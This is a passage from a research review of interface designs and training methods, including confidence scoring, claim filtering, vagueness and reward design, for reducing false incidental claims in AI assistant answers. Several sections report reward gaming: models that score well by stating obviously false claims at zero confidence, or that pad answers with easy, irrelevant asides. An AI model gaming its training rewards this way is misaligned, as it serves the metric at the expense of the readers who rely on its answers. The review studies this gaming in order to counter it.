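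With U-Lens, participants used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in about 22 minutes instead of 29. Even with U-Lens, however, they correctly judged only 72.5% of the passages they checked. The figure with the labels was 62.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Thirteen of the 18 participants said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct. One gave a person's birthplace as an example. This is the most direct evidence that an interface can get readers to check what they would otherwise skip, although it is self-reported.

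U-Lens also drew participants' attention away from the text it didn't mark. One participant admitted to not reading that text very carefully, and another said there was "no way" they would check an unmarked sentence.

### Highlighting doubtful sentences

A simpler design colours the doubtful parts of an answer and lets readers decide what to do about them. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*. Twelve people used AI answers to complete quizzes about invented company documents. The researchers had planted errors in many of the answers, and participants could open the documents to check.

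Participants got 78.1% of the quiz questions right with no highlighting and 84.4% when doubtful sentences appeared in a single colour. Accuracy was 87.5% when different colours distinguished claims that contradicted the documents from claims that the documents did not support. Adding explanations did not raise accuracy further (86.9%), although participants ranked that version as the most useful. They also opened the documents less often when they had explanations, but the evidence for this is weak.

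The highlighting in this experiment was unusually reliable. It marked all 104 sentences with planted errors and only 19 of the 501 correct sentences. In a follow-up, the researchers deliberately mislabeled half the answers. Participants scored 78.6% on those answers and 90.0% on the rest, though the two sets used different questions.

Highlighting passages by the AI's level of certainty may lead some readers to dismiss an answer instead of checking it. Li and Aral (2025) tested this kind of highlighting on AI search results with 4,927 US adults in *Human Trust in AI Search*. It made people trust the results less, even when it marked some passages as highly certain. People also clicked on fewer links and spent less time on the results.

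*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, with no sign that they became better at spotting errors. Showing it for relations between pieces of information made people less likely to click links or search the web, and they seemed to rely on the display instead.

People may like highlighting whether or not it helps. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants preferred a version that coloured every phrase by its factuality score. But the researchers wrote the answers and scores by hand, so this result doesn't show how well readers would do with scores from a real system.

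### Comparing several versions of an answer

*RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) has a model answer the same question several times and uses disagreement between the answers as a warning sign. The user reads one answer, sees how consistent each claim is with the other versions, and can open passages that support or contradict it. If one version dated the first ascent of Mont Blanc to 1788 and another to 1786, the user would know to check the date.

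RELIC can examine an aside in the same way as any other claim, but the other versions of the answer may not mention the aside, since the user didn't ask for it. The method also misses errors that a model makes every time. In *SpanUQ* (2026), human annotators checked 2,000 passages from a model's answers. Of the passages that such comparisons had marked as low in uncertainty, 8.6% were false because the model had repeated the same mistake across versions. Of those marked as high in uncertainty, 77.7% were false.

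Error detectors also miss some errors. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested a detector on 10,066 passages that people had marked as containing errors, and it flagged at least part of the passage in 74.9% of cases. A language model then reviewed the misses and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the people who had marked the passages. By that count, the detector missed real errors in about 9% of the marked passages.

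Failing to mark an error does the most harm when the reader would otherwise have caught it. Suppose an interface marks 90% of false asides and readers correctly judge 70% of the marked ones. They would catch 63% of false asides even if they ignored all unmarked text, which is probably far more than readers who usually skip asides would catch without help. Unmarked errors are likely to do more harm in the main answer, which readers might have checked if the missing mark hadn't reassured them.

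### Sources and retrieved passages

Sources can make checking quicker, but only if they cover the claim in doubt. A page about boiling points may confirm that water boils at 84 °C on a mountain's summit without mentioning who climbed the mountain or when. A separate source for each claim would help more with incidental claims, although readers might still take the link itself as proof.

Li and Aral found that reference links raised trust by about the same amount whether or not the links were valid. The links also led people to click more and spend more time on the results. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), naming sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual or technical subjects. Participants' trust did not always match the quality of the answer. But in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, real sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

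Even genuine search results can mislead readers. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong (2025) asked 15 people to judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease, first from memory and then with Google results beside them. With the results, participants recognised 77% of the correct answers, up from 70%. But they also accepted more wrong answers, an average of 1.47 out of two, up from 1.0, though this increase fell just short of statistical significance. Their time per question rose from 39 to 82 seconds.

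Showing readers the relevant passage can save some of this time. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were false. One group had the full article, another saw three passages that a word-matching search had selected for each answer, and a third read an AI's explanation of the answer.

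The first three rows of the table give the reported results. The last two are estimates calculated from the reported averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were false.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
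| False answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| True answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The explanations saved the most time, but participants who read them missed more than half of the false answers. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this because most answers were true, and these participants accepted nearly all of the true ones.

The explanations seem mainly to have made people more lenient, based on signal detection formulas. People's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d′) was about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanations. Their reluctance to reject an answer (c) was about 0.3, 0.1 and 1.2, in the same order. These figures are rough because they come from group averages.

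The explanations were also a poor test of what an AI checker could do. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, even when it was false. An AI instructed to look for errors might have helped more. For answers that summarised or listed several points, participants did somewhat better with the full article than with the passages, although the difference was not statistically significant.

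An interface could retrieve passages for an aside just as it does for a main answer, because the search starts from the claim. But participants in this experiment had to judge every claim, so the results show what helps people once they have decided to check and provide little evidence about how to get them to check an aside.

### Answers that reveal their own errors

An explanation should help readers reject a wrong answer as well as accept a right one. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call this property error verifiability in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, and measure it by comparing judgements of an answer with and without the model's explanation.

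They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the explanation. They then find the share of correct judgements in each group when raters can read the explanation. The verifiability score is the average of the four shares:

v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4.

A rater who accepts every answer gets full marks on the two groups of right answers and none on the two groups of wrong ones, for a score of 0.5. If nine in ten answers were right, the same rater's ordinary accuracy would be 90%.

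In a test by Zhu and colleagues, explanations did not help 19 students judge mathematics answers. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. For larger comparisons, the researchers used AI raters, which had agreed moderately with the students. More accurate models tended to have lower verifiability scores, mainly because the AI raters had more trouble recognising those models' wrong answers.

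Rewriting explanations in a clearer style did not reliably improve the scores. For mathematics, it helped to have a model compare an answer with alternative versions and rewrite the explanation to point out disagreements. The same method did not consistently help on factual questions, which is a reason to be cautious about using displays like RELIC to catch false dates.

For factual questions, it worked better to have a stronger model split the explanation into individual claims, check each one, and add notes to those it judged false or impossible to verify. This raised verifiability scores by 0.026 to 0.086 across two sets of questions and three models. Such a system could flag a false aside like any other claim. But the raters judged only whether the main answer was right, so we don't know from this experiment whether people would read the note or stop believing the aside. The stronger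 model can also make mistakes.

### Hedges and forced pauses

An assistant can also express doubt in words. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." with users. Irons and colleagues report that first-person hedges made people trust the AI less and judge more accurately. Warren, Eser and colleagues add in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) that the effects depended heavily on wording.

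Warren and colleagues ran the closest later test, though they did not repeat that experiment. They showed 5,151 adults in the United States a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or drug dosage. Some answers came with a confidence label or percentage, and others used wording that expressed confidence or doubt. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Whether the answer was correct made about the same difference to the ratings.

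In interviews, eight AI users disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took it to mean the chance that an answer was correct, but one thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer. A reader who believed that would have less reason to check any of the answer, including its incidental claims.

A hedge helps with asides only if it appears beside the doubtful claim. An "I'm not sure, but..." at the start of an answer does not show whether the boiling point or the date is in doubt. The model must also hedge at the right times. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reported that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues rewrote only the answers in which a model had the least confidence. In most cases this worked no better than hedging every answer or none, and the gains in verifiability were usually below 0.02.

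Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes users stop and think before they accept advice. *VArify* (2026) describes versions that delay the answer, ask users for their own judgement first or prompt them to consider risks and alternatives. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, but Zhu and colleagues say it does not make people better at deciding when to rely on AI.

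*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a later experiment with 400 people, who solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with an AI's advice. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some received advice that only implied the answer, so they had to work it out. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but none generally helped people distinguish good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

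Asking users for a judgement first is especially hard with asides, because users don't know which asides the answer will include. They can estimate the boiling point before seeing the answer, but have no reason to guess when climbers first reached the summit. A prompt after the answer could ask them to choose one claim to check. This would resemble the warning that helped Baker's students notice errors, but none of these experiments tried it.

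### Which designs have the best evidence?

The table ranks the designs by the strength of the evidence that they help people judge claims correctly. Evidence that shows only a change in trust gets little weight.

| Rank | Design | Can it point to an aside? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieved passages | Yes, if it retrieves them for each claim | Faster checks at similar accuracy among 162 people |
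| 2 | Links to sources | Yes, if each claim has its own link | Fewer wrong answers accepted among 308 people, but invalid links also raise trust |
| 3 | Ranked list (U-Lens) | Yes | Better choice of what to check among 18 people |
| 4 | Highlighted sentences | Yes | Better quiz scores among 12 people, but discouraging results in larger studies |
| 5 | Fact-check notes | Yes | Modest gains with AI raters |
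| 6 | Hedges and confidence labels | Only if attached to a claim | An early gain in accuracy, then small effects among 5,151 people |
| 7 | Cognitive forcing | Not in its usual form | Less overreliance, without better discrimination |
| 8 | Comparison of several answers | Yes | A useful warning sign, but no consistent gain on factual questions with AI raters |

The order would be different for readers who tend to skip asides. Passages and links help only people who have already decided to check something, so a ranked list like the one in U-Lens is more promising, though its trial was small. An interface could list the most doubtful claims with a retrieved passage beside each one, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

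## Can training or shorter answers reduce the problem?

Developers can also change the answers themselves. This could help even readers who check nothing, because a false date can't mislead them if the assistant leaves it out. Researchers have trained models to state their confidence in each claim, to drop or soften doubtful claims, and to say less. Several of these methods raise scores on automated tests, but the published results do not separate incidental claims from main answers.

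### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. To teach honest confidence, researchers use a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. One such rule is the Brier score. If the model states confidence c,

reward = −(1 − c)² if the claim is true, and −c² if it is false.

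Suppose a model is right about 60% of dates like that of the first ascent of Mont Blanc. If it states a confidence of 0.95, its average reward is −(0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95²), or about −0.36. If it states 0.6, its average reward is −0.24, the highest possible. For a claim that is true with probability p, the slope of the average reward with respect to the stated confidence c is 2(p − c), which is zero only when c = p. A logarithmic rule, which gives a reward of ln c for a true claim and ln(1 − c) for a false one, has the same optimum but penalizes confident errors more. Its reward for a false claim is −3.0 at a confidence of 0.95 and −4.6 at 0.99.

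Training a model with only a scoring rule can backfire, because the model can get a perfect score by making an obviously false claim and stating a confidence of zero. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics and reading questions with only the Brier or logarithmic reward, and it ended up getting almost nothing right.

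Adding 1 point for each correct answer solves this. With honest confidence, the average reward becomes p², so the model gains by being right. But doubling the weight of the Brier term changes the average to 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on those questions. In one test, doubling the weight cut accuracy on the hardest questions from 21.0% to 9.6%.

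If the reward in training is an average over all the claims in an answer, a model can also raise it by adding claims that are certain to be true, such as that Mont Blanc is a mountain. Training with such a reward could therefore produce more asides without making the existing ones more reliable.

### Confidence for each sentence or claim

LoVeC, a method that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *LOVEC*, trains a model to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. During training, a fact-checking model compares each sentence with reference documents and scores its accuracy on the same scale. With accuracy f and confidence c both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward for an answer of n sentences is

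reward = (λ/n) × Σ {1 + [f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)]/R},

where λ and R are constants that set the scale. The researchers added smaller rewards for informative answers and correct formatting. They also tried a version without this reward, in which the model learned from pairs of identical texts, one with accurate scores and one with random scores.

LoVeC was tested on biographies after being trained on a different set of topics. Its calibration error was 11.1 points when trained with the reward and 6.1 when trained with the pairs, compared with 29.5 for LUQ, an earlier method that compares several sampled answers. LoVeC was also about 20 times faster than LUQ in one test, because it writes each answer only once. The answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before, so LoVeC labels errors without removing them. The date 1788 would still appear in the answer, ideally with a low confidence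 score beside it.

LoVeC counts every sentence equally and gives each a single score. The first sentence of the specimen answer contains both the correct boiling point and the false date. A middling score would be well calibrated for that sentence as a whole, but the reader couldn't tell which claim was doubtful.

CURE, which Liu and Wang (2026) present in *Think Through Uncertainty*, avoids this by scoring atomic claims. The model reasons about the question, lists the claims it could make with a confidence for each, and then writes an answer from the list. It learns to do this in three stages. It first learns the format and practises producing claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning. It then sees pairs of lists containing the same claims, one with its original confidence scores and one with corrected scores, and learns to prefer the corrected list. In the last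 stage, it earns a reward for accuracy:

reward = Σ (z − 0.6),

where z is 1 for a claim that evidence supports and 0 for any other. A supported claim earns 0.4 and an unsupported one costs 0.6, so adding a claim pays only if it is more than 60% likely to be supported.

CURE's final answer leaves out every claim with a confidence below 80%. If its confidence were 95% for the boiling point on Mont Blanc and 70% for the date, the final answer would include only the boiling point.

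Liu and Wang trained for accuracy and confidence in separate stages because training for both together made the model overconfident, with about 95% of its confidence scores above 0.9. With separate stages, the share of claims by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, that were supported rose from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact. But the trained model gave a true claim a higher confidence score than a false one only about two-thirds of the time. On biographies, the untrained model did slightly better by this measure (0.69 vs. 0.68).

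CURE applies the same confidence threshold to main answers and asides. If it assigned 70% confidence to the boiling point and 95% to the date, it would delete the boiling point, which the user asked for, and keep the date. Its relevance check discourages off-topic answers, but the check applies to the answer as a whole and could easily miss one irrelevant date.

### Removing claims until the rest are probably true

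CURE's threshold of 0.8 does not guarantee any particular error rate. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, chooses a threshold to meet a target, using a set of answers whose claims someone has already checked. For each answer, researchers find the lowest confidence threshold that would have removed every false claim. If they have 99 answers and a target of 90%, they sort the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and use the 90th. A new answer of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering.

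Asides make this target harder to reach because each one could add an error. A filter may need a stricter threshold to compensate, which could remove a correct main answer.

In a 2024 paper, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès refined the method to keep more of the useful content. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, point out that removing claims does not work well when an answer makes only one claim, because removing it leaves no answer.

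Models can also learn to do the filtering themselves. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then answer from the reliable steps. To create the training examples, they had GPT-5 remove or tone down anything in an answer that came from an unreliable step. This raised the average share of supported claims in those answers from 67.8% to 79.8%.

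On five benchmarks, this training raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, another small open model, from 65.6 to 69.1. The score rises with both precision and the number of supported claims. Further training with a stronger model as teacher raised it to 70.6, while training the same model to decline questions when it was unsure cut it to 30.2. An assistant that is unsure of the date of a first ascent therefore has much better options than refusing the whole question.

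### Saying something less precise

A model that is unsure of a date can give a decade instead. Jiang and colleagues' method produces such broader answers by asking a model the same question 100 times and grouping answers that mean the same thing. It takes the most common answer, adds the ones closest to it in meaning, and has a language model write a claim that covers them all. It uses questions with known answers to determine how many of the 100 responses a claim must cover to reach a chosen accuracy.

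Suppose a model gives a date for the first ascent of Mont Blanc in 100 answers. The date is 1788 in 45 of them, 1786 in 30, 1787 in 15, and various years over the following century in the other ten. The most common date is wrong, but the model could cover the first three dates by writing that climbers first reached the summit "in the 1780s", which is true.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B on two sets of factual questions. Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer and stayed within the range the method predicted. Simply asking the model to be less specific worked poorly because the model tended to replace names with "someone" or "something". The researchers also trained models to rewrite claims this way, which improved accuracy on biographies even though the training data contained no biographies.

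However, vagueness can make a claim useless. One trained model changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to say only that he was born in 1994. When the researchers required more certainty, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate".

For a reader who checks nothing, a vaguer date may be safer than a hedged one. Someone who reads "possibly 1788" may remember the year and forget the "possibly", while "the 1780s" would still be true when remembered later. The method would help less with the remark about pressure cookers. If the model repeats the mistake in nearly all its answers, their agreement will make the claim look reliable. The vaguer claim that pressure cookers change the boiling point of water would be true but hardly worth including.

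The method's guarantee also holds only on average across the kinds of question used to calibrate it. The researchers used questions that call for a main answer, so the same settings may not suit asides. Adding asides to the calibration data would not fully solve this, because accuracy on asides could still be lower than the average.

### Matching the wording to the confidence

Retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration changes how sure a finished answer sounds. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, have several language models rate the confidence that an answer conveys. They summarise the ratings as a distribution, with a mean m and a spread that reflects how much the raters disagree. They then adjust the mean with a formula fitted to answers known to be right or wrong:

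adjusted confidence = σ(w × ln[m/(1 − m)] + b),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result back into a probability, and w and b are the fitted numbers. If w were 0.5 and b were −0.5, an answer that sounded 90% sure would get an adjusted confidence of about 65%. The system looks up hedges with similar ratings in a prepared list, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer. The date might become "probably first climbed in 1788".

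Across five models and three sets of questions, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58% and improved a measure of faithfulness by up to 66%. This measure is based on how much someone who believed the wording would have to change their mind after learning the truth.

Language models rated the hedges, so we don't know whether people would read the wording the same way. Earlier experiments also found that hedges had only small effects on users. Another limitation is that the method calculates one confidence level for the whole response. If doubt about the date made the assistant hedge the entire example answer, readers would be less sure of the correct boiling point too.

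### Leaving asides out

The simplest remedy is to answer the question and stop. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, shorter biographies were more accurate, probably because the model did not run out of facts it could state reliably. But for questions with a single answer, a shorter response can contain fewer errors and still have a lower precision score.

Wanner and colleagues' figures imply that the average single-answer response contained about 3.9 unsupported claims, of which only about 1.2 were vital to the answer. Cutting everything that was not vital would remove about 2.7 unsupported claims per response, but also about 15 supported ones, so precision (the percentage of claims that are supported) would fall by almost ten points. For a reader who might absorb any false claim in the answer, the number of errors matters more than precision.

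Some of the supported claims, such as a warning that ibuprofen is dangerous for people on warfarin, could matter a great deal. Suppose each of the 2.7 unsupported asides has a 10% chance of being used and would then do 10 units of harm. Removing them prevents 2.7 units of harm per answer. If one answer in 1,000 contains a warning that would prevent 5,000 units of harm, removing the warnings as well allows 5 units of harm per answer, which leaves the reader worse off. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies described here measured how often unrequested warnings help. A sensible compromise would be to include only asides that could change what the user should do, such as the drug warning but not the date of the first ascent.

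Training a model to say less does not ensure that it leaves out the right things. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same models with different rewards. One reward gave credit only to answers in which every sentence was supported. Another gave credit for covering the key points on a checklist written for each question. Optional points counted only after the answer had covered all the required ones. A third combined support, coverage and a judge's overall preference. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

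| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage of key points (0 to 1) | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The model rewarded only for supporting its claims wrote less and made fewer unsupported claims, but it also left out more of the information needed to answer the questions. Rewarding brevity could have the same effect unless the training also preserved the main answer.

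Other rewards push models towards longer answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on incomplete checklists made answers much longer, with more factual claims and more false ones. Longer answers tended to satisfy more of the checklist items that required something to be included, but not more of those that required something to be left out.

Training on human ratings may also teach models to write longer answers, if length sways raters as it swayed the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. But that experiment measured confidence, and people may trust a long answer more and still prefer a short one.

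### How much should each claim count?

Many rewards for accuracy count every claim equally. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB,

where F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weight of the last two terms.

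This reward encourages a model to add easy asides in two ways. The second term increases with each extra supported claim. The first term also rises with the number of claims, even if precision stays the same. At 80% precision, it is 4/6, or 0.67, for an answer with five claims and 16/21, or 0.76, for one with 20. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model with this method and found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies.

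Equal weighting does at least reward the model for getting asides right. VITAL precision scores only the vital claims, so if a developer used it as the whole reward instead, errors in the other claims would go unpenalized. The main answer might improve while the asides got worse.

Giving asides a smaller weight would have a milder effect, but the result depends on how the developer applies it. Suppose a developer kept CURE's reward for the main answer and multiplied it by 0.1 for asides. A false aside would lower the reward by 0.06 instead of 0.6. Adding an aside would still raise the expected reward whenever it was more than 60% likely to be true, but training would do much less to correct errors in asides. If the developer instead reduced only the credit for a true aside and kept the 0.6 deduction for every claim, even a true aside would lower the reward by 0.5. The model would then learn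 to leave out all asides, including warnings.

Wang and colleagues' results only partly support the worry that importance weighting makes asides less accurate. When they rewarded only key points, the share of fully supported answers fell by more than half. But the number of factual sentences more than doubled, which gave each answer more chances to contain an error, and support for individual claims changed much less during training. The training also rewarded covering a key point whether or not the statement was supported, so the errors could have been in the main answer.

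A developer could instead hold asides to a stricter standard than the main answer, because the user can do without them. If claims needed a more than 60% chance of being true to go in the main answer and more than 90% to go in an aside, a claim with an 80% chance would be included only in the main answer. None of the methods described here does this. The developer would also need to make an exception for warnings, which can be worth including even when the model is less sure of them.

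### Do the gains hold up, and do they reach readers?

Higher benchmark scores may not be reproducible in independent tests. Amatya and colleagues reran five methods for training models to be more accurate, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. When they applied all five to the same base model, none did significantly better than that model alone, except in two cases in the tests of long answers. The comparison is not entirely fair to every method. For example, their reproduction of *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used only a tenth of the original training.

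In the same study, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers. The study did not test LoVeC or CURE, but the result matters for CURE and for Luo and colleagues' method because both used VeriScore in training and testing. VeriScore gives credit for supported claims whether or not they are relevant, so some of the two methods' gains could come from making easier claims. Both methods were also tried only on models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the gains may differ in the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

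Even a gain in accuracy doesn't show what readers end up believing. A confidence score of 3 out of 10 beside a false date helps only if the reader notices the score and takes it seriously. Removing the date or making it vaguer requires less of the reader, but could also make the rest of the answer seem more trustworthy than it is.

Band and colleagues made an early attempt in 2024 to train a model to improve its readers' beliefs. According to Zhang and colleagues, they used reinforcement learning to produce text with phrases such as "I believe", aiming to help people who relied on the text make well-calibrated forecasts. Whether this would help with asides depends on what readers have to forecast. Suppose an answer about the temperature of boiling water on Mont Blanc also says, wrongly, that climbers first reached the summit in 1788. Training would penalize the confident false date only if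 readers had to judge the date as well as the temperature.
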